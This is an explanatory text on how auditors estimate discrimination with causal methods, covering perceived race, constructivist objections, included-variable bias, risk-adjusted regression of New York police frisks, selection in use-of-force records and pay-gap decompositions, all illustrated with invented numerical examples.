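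### The employer's perception of race

Donald Rubin, who coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation" with Paul Holland, later found a way to study discrimination that is consistent with it. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) studies the effect of the decision-maker's perception of an applicant's race instead of the effect of the race itself. An experimenter could change a recruiter's belief about whether an applicant is Black or White, for example by putting a different name on the application.

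Treating perceived race as the cause also changes which covariates come before the treatment, because the treatment now begins when the recruiter first perceives the applicant's race. By then the applicant already has a degree and a work history, so the auditor can match on both, even if earlier discrimination shaped them. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to prosecutors, who first perceive a suspect's race after the police have made the arrest.

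Suppose the invented employer also reads references, which the auditor doesn't have. Some former managers wrote worse references for Black workers because of prejudice, and this accounts for 4 of the 10 points that remain among applicants with equal degrees. The effect of perceived race on this employer's decisions is then 6 points. The references are an unobserved confounder because they reflect the former managers' prejudice, not the recruiter's.

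This approach shortens the list of possible confounders, because a factor can confound the comparison only if it, or some trace of it, reached the decision-maker. If the decision-maker is software that scores a form, the auditor may be able to obtain the complete list of inputs.

But the approach needs a specific decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, says that it works for a jury or for a company that has been sued, but not for "the set of all employers in the United States". Employers don't all perceive a worker's sex at a single moment, and it is hard to imagine what would happen if they all perceived it differently. The approach therefore doesn't cover the effect of gender on salaries nationwide, and it can't justify the analysis of census pay by Khademi and colleagues.

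The approach also excuses the decision-maker from responsibility for whatever happened earlier. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, thinks this usually fits employment law, which typically doesn't hold an employer responsible for other people's discrimination before the job application. It fits less well when a university gives women's teams less money because its female students show less interest in sport. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped their interests, and the law may be meant to make the university counteract it. An auditor who agrees can't match on interest in sport, and having fewer covariates makes ignorability harder to defend.

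### Race as a bundle

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) divide race into elements, such as a person's name, skin colour or neighbourhood. Researchers can't assign someone a race, but they may be able to change one element or compare people who differ in it. Sen and Wasow recommend studies that measure how people respond to a racial cue, and studies that compare members of the same racial group who differ in some element that could change.

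Names are a convenient cue because they are closely tied to race. Wasow and Sen's 2025 presentation of the argument, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, lists the racial make-up of several American surnames. About 90% of people called Washington are Black, and about 98% of people called Yoder are White. The presentation also cites evidence that the elements of race matter to different degrees in different places. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black or Afro-descendant, skin tone explains more of the economic variation than racial category does, while racial category plays a larger role in Guatemala.

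This account challenges the assumption, usually not discussed in matched audits, that the treatment comes in only one form. Khademi and colleagues call this assumption "trivially satisfied" because the sensitive attribute serves as the treatment. But if race is a bundle, an applicant's name, accent and address are separate treatments that may have different effects. The gap that remains after matching then combines those effects in proportions the auditor doesn't know.

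Studying one element at a time avoids this problem but answers a narrower question. The effect of a name isn't the effect of race, and a name can also suggest a person's class or age. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger therefore speaks of manipulating signals of race, meaning variables that reliably track it. Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* treats what counts as such a signal as a partly sociological and partly normative question. For example, an auditor who treats an applicant's address as a signal of race will regard a penalty for certain addresses as discrimination, while one who treats it as a measure of commuting time will match on it.

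### Changing people's circumstances

The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson looked for a causal interpretation of race coefficients that doesn't require anyone's race to change. They imagine changing people's circumstances and ask how much of the racial gap would remain. *Rejoinder* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) explains that the meaning of a race coefficient depends on whether the researcher adjusts for people's socioeconomic status in early life or later in life.

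Suppose that parents' wealth affects job offers at the invented employer only through degrees. If the Black applicants' parents had been as wealthy as the White applicants' parents, 50% of the Black applicants would have had degrees instead of 40%. Their offer rate would have been 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, and the gap would have been 13 points. If their degree rate had also matched the White applicants' rate of 60%, their offer rate would have been 28% and the gap 10 points.

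These numbers can help someone decide whether to spend money on poor families or on universities. They don't explain the remaining 10 points, which may come from the employer's prejudice, from references or from something else. They also depend on the assumption that no hidden confounder distorts the apparent effect of wealth or degrees. If ambitious people are more likely both to get a degree and to impress recruiters, for example, giving more people degrees would close less of the gap than the calculation suggests. But the auditor no longer needs to treat race as if it were randomly assigned.

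### The objection that race includes what auditors hold fixed

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu start from the constructivist view that race is a social category, which a society creates by attaching differences in wealth, neighbourhood, policing and expectations to people's ancestry and appearance. These differences partly define the category, so they aren't simply its causes or effects. On this view, an auditor who compares Black and White people with the same wealth, neighbourhood and police record has removed much of what race is, and can't call what remains the effect of race. This objection is separate from the difficulty of changing a person's race.

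Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, quotes Kohler-Hausmann's 2019 conclusion that race "cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment" in this kind of causal model. Hu (2026), in *Racial difference and difference-making*, describes the problem as a conflict between two widely held ideas. The first is that a cause makes a difference when things are otherwise equal, and the second is that race marks social differences. If the second is true, it is unclear what it would mean for people of different races to be otherwise equal.

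Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the objection to perceived race in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*. They argue that people often don't perceive race separately from the other features that matter to a decision. Leavitt discusses their example of a prosecutor who reads files on two people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The location is the same in both files, but it makes a Black suspect "expected" and a White suspect "unexpected". Similarly, a recruiter who sees a two-year gap in a CV might assume that a White applicant was travelling and a Black applicant was in prison. An auditor who matched on career gaps would then be comparing applicants whose gaps the recruiter had interpreted differently.

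Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers must first define what just treatment would be, given the social differences that define race. The examples of the prosecutor and the CV give weaker support for abandoning causal estimates altogether. In the CV example, an auditor can count the recruiter's assumption about prison as part of the effect of perceived race, because the recruiter would have assumed something else about a White applicant.

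The objection has more force when the auditor decides what to include in the causal model. Phenomenal World (2020), in an essay on race and wages, compares a simple causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from race to wages, to a more complex one that also includes a worker's position in a divided labour market. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which diagram to use. Someone who says that a match caused a fire usually treats the oxygen as a background condition. The simple diagram leaves out the structure of the labour market in the same way, so an auditor who relies on it has already decided that the audit is not about that structure.

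### Recent replies

*On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a conference abstract from 2022, argues that on many constructivist views a person's race can change. If society makes the categories, it could have classified the same person differently. For example, someone most Brazilians regard as White may count as Black in the United States. This weakens Holland's objection but doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's, because the auditor still has to decide which other features would change with the classification.

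Causal models normally require modularity, meaning that one variable can be changed without also changing the others by definition. Race seems to break this rule if neighbourhood is part of race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) treats race as a higher-level description of the features that make it up, much as temperature is a higher-level description of the motion of molecules. On this view, race can be a cause without being separable from those features, just as a rise in temperature can melt ice even though it always involves a change in how the molecules move.

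Their method requires the modeller to declare which features make up race and which are its effects. If living in a certain neighbourhood is part of being Black in some city, then an employer who rejects people from that neighbourhood is treating them worse because of race. If the neighbourhood is only an effect of race, the auditor needs a different argument to call the rejections direct discrimination. The method doesn't settle which is true, but it makes the assumption visible so that critics can challenge it.

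Leavitt thinks that both Sen and Wasow and the constructivists make the same mistake, which is to assume that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. People classify each other by actual or presumed descent, so someone's race can stay the same while their other features vary. A White suspect arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still White. This allows an auditor to define several effects of race on a decision-maker. Let y(z, v) be the average response to an application that gives the applicant's race as z (1 for Black, 0 for White) and has other contents v. The two extremes are:

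- All-else-equal effect: Σ [y(1, v) − y(0, v)] ρ(v), where ρ is one mix of applications that the auditor uses for both groups.
- Within-race effect: Σ y(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ y(0, v) q₀(v), where q₁ and q₀ are the mixes typical of Black and White applicants.

At the hypothetical employer, the all-else-equal effect, which holds both degrees and references fixed, is 6 points against Black applicants. The within-race effect is the full 16 points. A mixed effect, which holds degrees fixed but lets references differ, is 10 points.

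Whether a study estimates an all-else-equal effect or a within-race effect can change its finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on campaigning in Spanish to see whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect showed a clear preference. Leavitt also discusses a study of French employers that compared Muslim and Christian applicants who were all of Senegalese origin. This comparison isolates religion but leaves out the Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin who are at the centre of the French debate.

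The within-race effect is causal in the sense that the decision-maker would respond differently to the other mix of applications. But the effect alone can't show that the decision-maker considers race. If the invented employer ignored race and weighed degrees and references as before, the within-race effect would still be 10 points. Calling those points racial discrimination requires an argument that the employer shouldn't have relied on degrees and references.

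Health researchers have made such arguments openly. In 2002 the US Institute of Medicine defined disparities in care to exclude differences due to clinical need or patients' preferences. Researchers who follow this definition statistically equalize health across racial groups but leave differences in income and other socioeconomic factors in place.

The philosopher James Woodward, known for an account of causation based on interventions, prefers to avoid the phrase "effect of race". Woodward (2026) argues in *Race as a Cause* that when nobody can say how to change a supposed cause, the causal claim is often unclear and should be replaced with a more specific one. "Race caused the rejection" might become "the recruiter believed the applicant was Black and rejected them for it", or "the degree requirement excluded people whose schools were poor". This advice seems the most practical for an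 auditor, who can work out what to match on from either of the specific claims but not from the general one. Woodward shares several of the constructivists' criticisms but defends causal analysis as central to reducing racial inequality.

### What to match on in the hiring audit

The total effect of race is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where each term gives applicants the degree and references that the race in that term would have led to. A direct effect is E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)], where the mediator m, here the degree, is the same in both terms. Holland would reject both effects as undefined, while VanderWeele and Robinson interpret adjusted gaps as the disparity that would remain if people's circumstances changed. For readers who accept both effects as defined, estimating each one has different requirements.

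| Quantity | Size of the gap | What the auditor can match on | What would be an unobserved confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of race | 13 points | Circumstances at birth, such as parents' wealth | Another inherited circumstance that affects offers, such as the region where the family lived |
| Direct effect, excluding degrees | 10 points | Circumstances at birth and degrees | The same inherited circumstances, and anything that affects both degrees and offers, such as ambition |
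| Effect of perceived race on this employer | 6 points | Everything in the application, including degrees, work history and references | Anything else that the recruiter took into account and that differs between the groups |
| Descriptive gap | 16 points overall, 10 at equal degrees | Any covariates that make the comparison useful | None, because the auditor makes no causal claim |

If an auditor agrees with the constructivists that inherited poverty is part of what race is, they would put the total effect at 16 points and wouldn't match on parents' wealth either.

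Interview scores don't belong in the match for any of the causal quantities in the table. The recruiter gives the score after perceiving the applicant's race, so prejudice may already have lowered it.

The missing references matter differently in each row. Their influence is part of the total effect, because former managers' prejudice is one way race affects a career. It is also part of the direct effect, which excludes only what passes through degrees. But the references confound the effect of perceived race on this employer's decisions, and an auditor who lacks them will overstate that effect by 4 points. The descriptive gap is correct without them, though it gives a reader less reason to suspect the employer. An employer can therefore reasonably object that the auditor lacked the references if the claim is about its own recruiters, but not if the claim is about the total effect of race.

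The direct effect is harder to estimate than the total effect, even for an attribute like sex that is nearly random at birth. Few hidden factors could confound the total effect of sex on later pay. But estimating the direct effect involves comparing men and women with the same education, and who gets a degree is not random. If women faced higher barriers to getting a degree, the women who got one may be more ambitious on average than the men who did, and a comparison of female and male graduates would then understate the discrimination that women face afterwards.

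## What goes wrong when auditors match on too much, or on people already selected?

Matching on more covariates leaves fewer hidden factors, but a covariate can also be the means by which a rule harms a group. The best-known example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. Black workers were less likely than White workers to have one, and the company hadn't shown that the jobs needed one. The Court ruled the requirement unlawful regardless of the company's motive.

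The legal scholar Ian Ayres pointed out that the usual statistical adjustment, here for education, would hide the harm. The company applies the diploma rule to everyone, so an auditor who compares Black and White workers with the same education will find that it promotes them equally often. This error, called included-variable bias, comes from adjusting for a factor that carries or hides the unfairness the auditor wants to measure.

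### The diploma rule in numbers

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, give a simple model of the case in which only two things affect promotion:

chance of promotion = E × H

E is a worker's experience, measured as the share of employees with less time at the company. H is 1 for workers with a diploma and 0 for everyone else. The formula doesn't include race.

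Suppose 70% of White workers and 30% of Black workers have diplomas, and both groups are equally experienced. At the median level of experience (E = 0.5), half of the workers with diplomas get a promotion and nobody else does, so 35% of the White workers and 15% of the Black workers at that level are promoted.

An auditor who matches on experience alone finds a gap of 20 percentage points, and one who matches on experience and diplomas finds no gap. Both findings are correct. The absence of a gap after matching on both shows that the company didn't treat workers differently because of their race, which lawyers call disparate treatment. The 20 points measure disparate impact, an unjustified adverse effect of a rule on a group, whatever the intention. So an auditor who matches on diplomas and then announces that the company's promotions are fair has drawn a conclusion about disparate impact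 after testing only for disparate treatment.

The diploma resembles the mediators in the hiring audit, but this problem can arise even if race has no effect on who has a diploma. Jung and colleagues assume only that the two are correlated. To avoid included-variable bias, an auditor therefore has to ask whether each covariate is a good reason for the decision, not just whether it comes after race.

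### Risk-adjusted regression

Dropping the diploma gives the right answer in this model because the diploma is defined as irrelevant to the job. Real covariates are rarely so clear-cut. Workers with a diploma may do the job slightly better than equally experienced workers without one, in which case leaving it out may cause omitted-variable bias. But controlling for it in an ordinary regression removes its full effect on the employer's decisions from the estimated disparity, even if the employer gave it far more weight than its value for predicting performance justifies.

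Jung and colleagues developed risk-adjusted regression to deal with both problems. It replaces the list of covariates with a single number called risk, which is the estimated chance of the outcome that the decision is supposed to be about. When a police officer decides whether to frisk someone (pat down their outer clothing), risk is the chance that the person is carrying a weapon. The method has three steps.

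1. **Estimate risk.** The auditor takes the people whom officers frisked and fits a model that predicts from all the recorded covariates whether the officer found a weapon. The auditor then uses this model to estimate the risk of everyone whom officers stopped, including those they didn't frisk.
2. **Compare decisions at equal risk.** The auditor fits a second model, which predicts whether officers frisked a person from the person's group and estimated risk alone:

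   log-odds of a frisk = θ(group) + g(risk)

The function g describes how frisks depend on risk. The difference between two groups' values of θ is the risk-adjusted disparity. To test for hidden factors, the auditor calculates how much the disparity could change if the risk estimates were wrong by a given amount.

Like a propensity score, the risk estimate condenses many covariates into one number. But matching on a propensity score balances every covariate, relevant or not, while matching on risk weights each covariate by how strongly it is associated with weapons.

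### Frisks in New York

Frisks suit this method well because they have a clear purpose, the officer's safety, and a result that is easy to record. Jung and colleagues used records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York police between 2008 and 2011. They fitted the risk model to frisks from the first two years and used it to estimate risk for the 1.2 million stops in the last two.

Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The size of the disparity depends heavily on what the auditor adjusts for:

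| Adjustment | Black pedestrians' odds of a frisk, relative to White | Hispanic pedestrians' odds, relative to White |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for everything removes most of the disparity, partly because of covariates such as "furtive movements", a box on the stop form. Officers ticked it at different rates for different races, but it was a poor predictor of weapons. An auditor who matches on it treats it as a good reason for a frisk. The box also records the officer's own impression, which prejudice may already have affected, as with the interview scores in the hiring audit.

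Adjusting for risk alone makes the disparity larger than making no adjustment. The White pedestrians whom officers stopped had an average estimated risk of carrying a weapon of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had based frisks on risk, they would have frisked White pedestrians more often than the others. But they paid little attention to risk, and frisked over 40% of even the least risky people they stopped.

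Jung and colleagues used artificial data to demonstrate that a risk-adjusted disparity doesn't show that officers took race into account. They kept the covariates and races of real stops and simulated frisks that depended on the recorded circumstances but never directly on race. The true odds ratios for being frisked at equal risk were still 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, relied on poor signs of danger. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these values almost exactly. Adjusting for all the recorded covariates gave roughly equal frisk rates, which correctly indicates that there was no disparate treatment but misses the disparate impact.

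### Could hidden factors explain the disparity?

Officers may notice things the form doesn't record, such as how someone answers questions. Jung and colleagues first accounted for this by assuming a hidden yes-or-no factor that could be as common or rare as necessary in each group. Even if it tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds that the person had a weapon, Black and Hispanic pedestrians would still have been more likely to be frisked than equally risky White pedestrians.

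To judge whether tripling was a demanding enough test, they went back to the artificial data and deleted 20 covariates that described why the officer had made the stop. The range of results under the tripling test easily included the true disparity. The deletion changed the estimates surprisingly little, because a hidden factor makes much difference only if it is fairly common and also related to risk, frisks and race, and few of the 20 met those conditions. For example, a suspicious object was a good sign of a weapon but rare.

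Jung and colleagues later replaced this test with one that has a single setting, ε, which is the average difference between the true and the estimated risks:

(1/n) × Σ |true risk − estimated risk| ≤ ε

For any chosen ε, a computer search finds the largest and smallest possible disparities, excluding any true risks that contradict the records. In particular, the average risk among the people frisked must match how often officers found weapons on them. An auditor can explain ε to a police chief more easily than the strength of a hypothetical factor.

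They used this test when they considered whether police might have good reasons for different policies in different neighbourhoods. They divided the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the people stopped, and found broadly similar disparities in all three. But these results were less robust than the citywide result. In the precincts where at least 97% of stops were of non-White people, an average error of 0.7 percentage points could reverse the disparity. This error is large relative to the average risk of 1.7%, and it corresponds to severe confounding in their simulations.

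This fragility probably arises partly because ε is an average over everyone, which lets the search assign nearly all of the error to one small group. If White people make up 3% of stops, an average error of 0.7 points overall allows an average error of about 23 points (0.7 / 0.03) for White people. The model is unlikely to have been that wrong about them, so the reversal in these precincts is better evidence that there were too few White people for a firm comparison than that there was no disparity.

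### What risk-adjusted regression assumes

The method assumes that risk covers nearly everything that should matter to the decision. This may be false if, for example, finding a weapon near a school is more valuable than finding one elsewhere. The auditor can then adjust for closeness to a school as well as for risk. But every additional covariate may bring back included-variable bias, so the auditor needs a specific reason for each. In New York, for instance, adjusting for location reduced the Hispanic disparity from 1.9 to 1.6, but 1.6 is the better figure only if the police had a good reason to frisk people more readily in some places.

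The first step also needs a kind of ignorability. Among people with the same covariates, those whom officers frisked must have been as likely to carry a weapon as those they didn't frisk. If officers frisked the people who gave suspicious answers, the model will overestimate the risk of the others. Officers left a larger share of White pedestrians unfrisked, so this error could inflate White pedestrians' estimated risk the most and make the disparity look too large. A lender's records have a similar gap because they show repayment only for approved loans.

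Another assumption is that the recorded outcome is the right one and doesn't depend on race. Whether someone is carrying a weapon is fairly objective. An employer's performance ratings are a worse choice because a prejudiced manager may have written them. A risk model that predicts those ratings would then treat the prejudice as a legitimate reason for a disparity.

A single disparity figure also averages over people at different levels of risk. In New York, officers frisked White pedestrians less often than Black or Hispanic pedestrians at every level, so averaging didn't change who fared better in those comparisons. But officers were more likely to frisk Hispanic pedestrians than Black pedestrians at low risk, and less likely to at high risk. Which of these two groups fared worse overall depends on how the auditor weights the risk levels.

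Auditors can instead compare the existing disparity with the one that the best available policy would produce. In New York, officers could have found the same number of weapons with far fewer frisks, especially of Black and Hispanic people, if they had frisked only the people most likely to have a weapon. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel weigh this approach against risk adjustment in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (2024), and apply their analysis to searches in about 1.5 million police stops in California. They conclude that the strengths and weaknesses of each approach depend on the setting.

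### People who never enter the records

Risk adjustment and ordinary matched audits include only people who were stopped, and officers chose whom to stop. The White pedestrians they stopped were higher risk, which suggests that officers needed less evidence to stop someone who was Black or Hispanic, though a comparison of success rates like this (an outcome test) is only weak evidence on its own. If officers did need less evidence, they also saw White people who behaved in the same way as some of the minority pedestrians they stopped, but neither stopped nor recorded them.

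In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2016), Fryer found that Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than White people to experience non-lethal force in interactions with the police. Controlling for the context and for civilians' behaviour reduced the gap but couldn't fully explain it. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo replied in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) that such estimates can be much too low, because discrimination in stops distorts any comparison among the people stopped.

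Suppose officers come across 500 minority and 500 White civilians. In each group, 200 are involved in something serious, such as an assault, and officers stop all of them. The other 300 in each group are doing something minor, such as loitering, and officers stop only the minority civilians.

| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 200 stops, force in 60 | 200 stops, force in 30 |
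| Minor incidents | 300 stops, force in 15 | No stops |
| Force as a share of recorded stops | 75 / 500 = 15% | 30 / 200 = 15% |
| Force as a share of all encounters | 75 / 500 = 15% | 30 / 500 = 6% |

The officers are twice as likely to use force against minority civilians as against White civilians in serious incidents. They stop only minority civilians in minor incidents, and they seldom use force in those stops. The minor stops lower the average rate of force for minority civilians, so the stop records show no disparity.

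Matching would help if the records included how serious each incident was. The auditor would then find that officers used force in 30% of serious stops of minority civilians and 15% of serious stops of White civilians. The auditor would have to drop the minor stops because they would have no matches, and would therefore miss the discrimination they involved. If the records omit seriousness, it is an unobserved confounder that differs between the groups because of the discrimination in stops.

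Knox and colleagues showed how to correct the estimate under certain assumptions. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, set out three that do most of the work:

- Officers never use force without recording a stop.
- Officers never stop a White civilian whom they wouldn't have stopped as a member of a minority.
- Within the same patrol context, such as the same beat at the same time of day, every encounter is equally likely to be with a minority civilian.

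The only encounters missing from the records are then those with White civilians whom officers would have stopped if they had been members of a minority, and none of these involved force. Let d be the share of minority stops that officers wouldn't have made if the civilian had been White. The rate of force against White civilians in all encounters that could have led to a stop is then

recorded White rate × (1 − d)

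In the example, d is 300 / 500 = 60%, so the corrected White rate is 15% × 0.4 = 6%, which is the true rate. If d were 30%, the corrected rate would be 10.5% and the gap would be 4.5 points instead of 9. The auditor can't determine d from the stop records, and so has to try a range of values or estimate it from other evidence.

The second assumption is probably not exactly true. Leavitt and colleagues think it plausible that officers rarely stop people only for being White, but less plausible that they never do. For instance, a White person may attract suspicion by standing out in a mostly Black neighbourhood.

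### When somebody else makes the next decision

Knox and colleagues suggested that their criticism applied well beyond the use of force. Gaebler and colleagues disagree, arguing that auditors can still measure discrimination by a second decision-maker even if the first one discriminated when choosing the cases.

Their main example is a prosecutor's decision whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. Since the prosecutor perceives a suspect's race only after the arrest, an auditor who studies arrested people only isn't removing part of the effect. Let M = 1 mean that the police arrested the person, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the charging decisions if the prosecutor perceives the person as Black or as White. The quantity of interest is

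E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M = 1]

The auditor can estimate it if there is overlap and if a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability holds:

Y(a) ⊥ A | X, M = 1, for a = 0 and a = 1

Here A is the race that the prosecutor perceives. The condition is ordinary ignorability restricted to people who reached the second stage.

The police may well have arrested Black people on weaker evidence, so that the arrested Black and White people differ. But if the prosecutor works only from a file, this difference can affect the charging decision only through the file. An auditor with the same file can match on its contents without knowing why the police made each arrest. Gaebler and colleagues argue that the apparent selection problem in this setting is an ordinary problem of omitted variables.

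Suppose a prosecutor reads the reports of all 700 invented stops. An auditor with the same reports can compare the prosecutor's decisions about the 200 minority and 200 White civilians in serious incidents, even though the police discriminated in deciding whom to stop. The auditor can't make that comparison for the 300 minor incidents, because all of them involve minority civilians.

### A simulation with and without the arrest report

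Gaebler and colleagues tested this argument on a simulated district where they knew the true effect. Police saw 30% of White people and 20% of Black people taking part in a drug deal, but were more likely to arrest a Black person than a White person who had behaved the same way. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to write in the arrest report that a Black person had been dealing. The prosecutor saw only the person's race, criminal record and arrest report. A previous drug conviction added 40 percentage points to the chance of being charged, a report of dealing added 20, and being Black added between 20 and 40, depending on the version of the simulation.

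They ran 25 versions with different amounts of discrimination by the police and the prosecutor, and created 10,000 data sets of 100,000 people for each. When the analysis included the arrest report, the estimates were correct on average, however much the police had discriminated. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 94% to 96% of the data sets.

When the analysis left out the report, the intervals contained the true effect in 1% to 30% of the data sets, and the average estimate was too low in every version. The arrested Black people were less likely to have been dealing, and on average their reports were less incriminating. The prosecutor was charging them on weaker evidence, but an auditor without the reports couldn't see this.

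The error is smaller than the figures of 1% to 30% suggest. Based on the probabilities in the simulation, the estimates without the report should be only one or two percentage points too low, when the true effect was at least 20 points. The intervals miss the true effect because each data set contains some 24,000 to 30,000 arrests, so they extend only about one point on either side of the estimate. The auditor would have been nearly right about the size of the discrimination but far too confident about the precision. The error would have been larger if the missing document had influenced charges more strongly or differed more between the groups.

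Subset ignorability is most believable when the decision-maker works from a written file. Even then, the file may be missing forensic evidence or witness statements that prosecutors saw but the auditor never did, so Gaebler and colleagues also ran a sensitivity analysis when they applied the method to real charging decisions.

The method also leaves out what the police did, including any exaggeration in their reports, just as the effect of perceived race in the hiring audit left out the former managers' prejudice. An auditor who wants the combined effect of the arrest and the charge has to start with everyone the police stopped, but arrest records don't include the people they let go.

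Gaebler and colleagues point out that starting at an earlier stage doesn't remove selection altogether. Officers stop only some of the people they notice, and they notice only some of the people in the neighbourhoods they patrol. There is no obvious moment when race begins to have an effect, so researchers have to choose a starting point for every study. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a study merely because its subjects had already been selected, but it doesn't help an auditor whose question is about the selection.

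### Force by a single officer

The reply to Knox and colleagues is weakest in the case they wrote about, where one officer decides both whom to stop and whether to use force. The officer usually perceives the person's race before either decision, and it is hard to imagine that perception changing between the two. Gaebler and colleagues accept that this makes discrimination in the later decision difficult to isolate. The officer also reacts to a live encounter instead of a file, so the auditor is unlikely to have everything the officer saw. Perceived race can change in some cases, such as when an officer pulls over a driver after glimpsing their skin tone and then forms a different impression from the name on the driving licence.

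Without a second decision-maker, the auditor must rely on assumptions about the stops and the encounters. Leavitt and colleagues examined both together, using New York stop records from 2003 to 2013. They first chose a level of discrimination in stops and corrected for the missing White civilians, as Knox and colleagues had done. At plausible levels of discrimination, they found a substantial racial disparity in the use of force.

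They then relaxed the assumption that, within a patrol context, every encounter is equally likely to be with a minority civilian. Imagine two officers on the same beat who both ignore race. One uses force in 30% of encounters and the other in 10%. The more forceful officer prefers blocks with more minority residents and meets 80 minority and 40 White civilians, while the other meets 60 of each. Together they use force against 30 of 140 minority civilians (21%) and 18 of 100 White civilians (18%). This disparity arises even though neither officer would have treated any civilian differently if that person had been of another race.

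Leavitt and colleagues describe this bias with Γ, a limit on how far the odds of meeting a minority civilian can differ between encounters in the same context. If Γ is 1, the odds are the same in every encounter. In the example, the odds are 2 to 1 for one officer and even for the other, so Γ is 2. In the New York data, fairly small departures from 1 undermined the conclusion that officers discriminated in their use of force. The size of departure needed depended on the level of discrimination in stops they assumed, so an auditor can't test the two assumptions separately.

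They also used census data to check whether departures of this size were possible. Officers can choose where in their area to patrol, but not who lives there, so a beat where every block has the same racial mix leaves little room for this kind of bias. Most patrol areas were varied enough for officers to have met minority civilians at such different rates, but the census data can't show whether they did. Records of where each officer went would be more informative, since an auditor could then compare officers who patrolled the same blocks.

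## What does a remaining gap mean, and what does a vanished gap mean?

Suppose an auditor matches women and men at a company on years of experience and finds that the women earn $4 an hour less. The company may pay women less for the same work, but unrecorded factors, badly measured covariates, poor matches, a lack of overlap between the groups and chance can each widen or narrow the remaining gap.

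| Source of error | The gap looks too large if | The gap looks too small if |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded factors | Men have more of something that raises pay, such as night shifts | Women have more of it |
| Badly measured covariates | Men have the higher average on a covariate that raises pay | Women have the higher average |
| Poor matches | The matched men have slightly more experience than the women | They have slightly less |
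| Lack of overlap | The employees left out have a smaller gap than the rest | They have a larger gap |
| Chance | The sample happens to include unusually well-paid men | It happens to include unusually well-paid women |

Unequal treatment can also hide itself. If the company underpays women in sales and overpays them in accounts, the average gap may be zero.

Matches are poor because exact counterparts are scarce. Suppose men at the company have more experience on average, and the auditor accepts any man within two years of a woman's experience. The men in that range will tend to have more experience than she does. If each extra year is worth $1 an hour and the matched men have half a year more experience on average, the mismatch adds 50 cents an hour to the gap.

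When the groups don't fully overlap, matching drops people who have no counterpart, so an auditor would miss the underpayment of women in a job that no man holds. Regression keeps these people and extends its fitted line to estimate what they would have earned, which can be badly wrong. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (2021), a study of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland, found that standard estimates of the unexplained pay gap fell by up to 39% when the analysis included only comparable women and men.

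A confidence interval covers only one of these errors, chance. With 50 women and 50 men whose hourly pay has a standard deviation of $10, the 95% interval around a $4 gap runs from about 10 cents to $7.90. An auditor who tests 20 departments that all pay fairly should still expect about one significant gap at the usual 5% level.

### The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Economists often report a residual gap as the "unexplained" part of a decomposition. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published an early version in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version in 1973. In the regression version, the analyst fits one pay equation for men and another for women, then splits the difference in average pay into a part due to different covariates and a part due to different equations.

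With one covariate, the decomposition is

average pay gap = (X̄ₘ − X̄w) × βₘ + [(αₘ − αw) + X̄w × (βₘ − βw)]

Here X̄ is a group's average experience, α is its starting pay, β is its raise per year of experience, and m and w stand for men and women. The first term is the explained part and the square brackets contain the unexplained part.

Suppose men at the company start at $20 an hour and gain $1 for each year of experience, while women start at $19 and gain 50 cents. Men average 10 years of experience and women average 6, so men earn $30 on average and women earn $22. The $8 gap splits into

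- Explained: (10 − 6) × $1 = $4
- Unexplained: ($20 − $19) + 6 × ($1 − $0.50) = $4

This calculation values the difference in experience at men's rates. At women's rates, the explained part is 4 × $0.50 = $2 and the unexplained part is $6. The unexplained share is therefore either half or three-quarters of the gap, depending on which rates are used.

The two answers differ because they are averages over different people. The $4 is the average gap at women's experience levels, and the $6 is the average gap at men's. Matching has the same ambiguity. An auditor who matches every woman to a man with the same experience will estimate $4, and one who matches every man to a woman with the same experience will estimate $6.

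### Other choices of reference

If the company treated men and women equally, it might pay everyone at rates different from both men's and women's current ones. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the main proposals for this reference pay are all weighted averages of what a person would earn as a man and as a woman. In the example, equal weights give an unexplained part of $5, and weighting by each sex's share of the workforce gives $4.80 if 60% of the employees are men.

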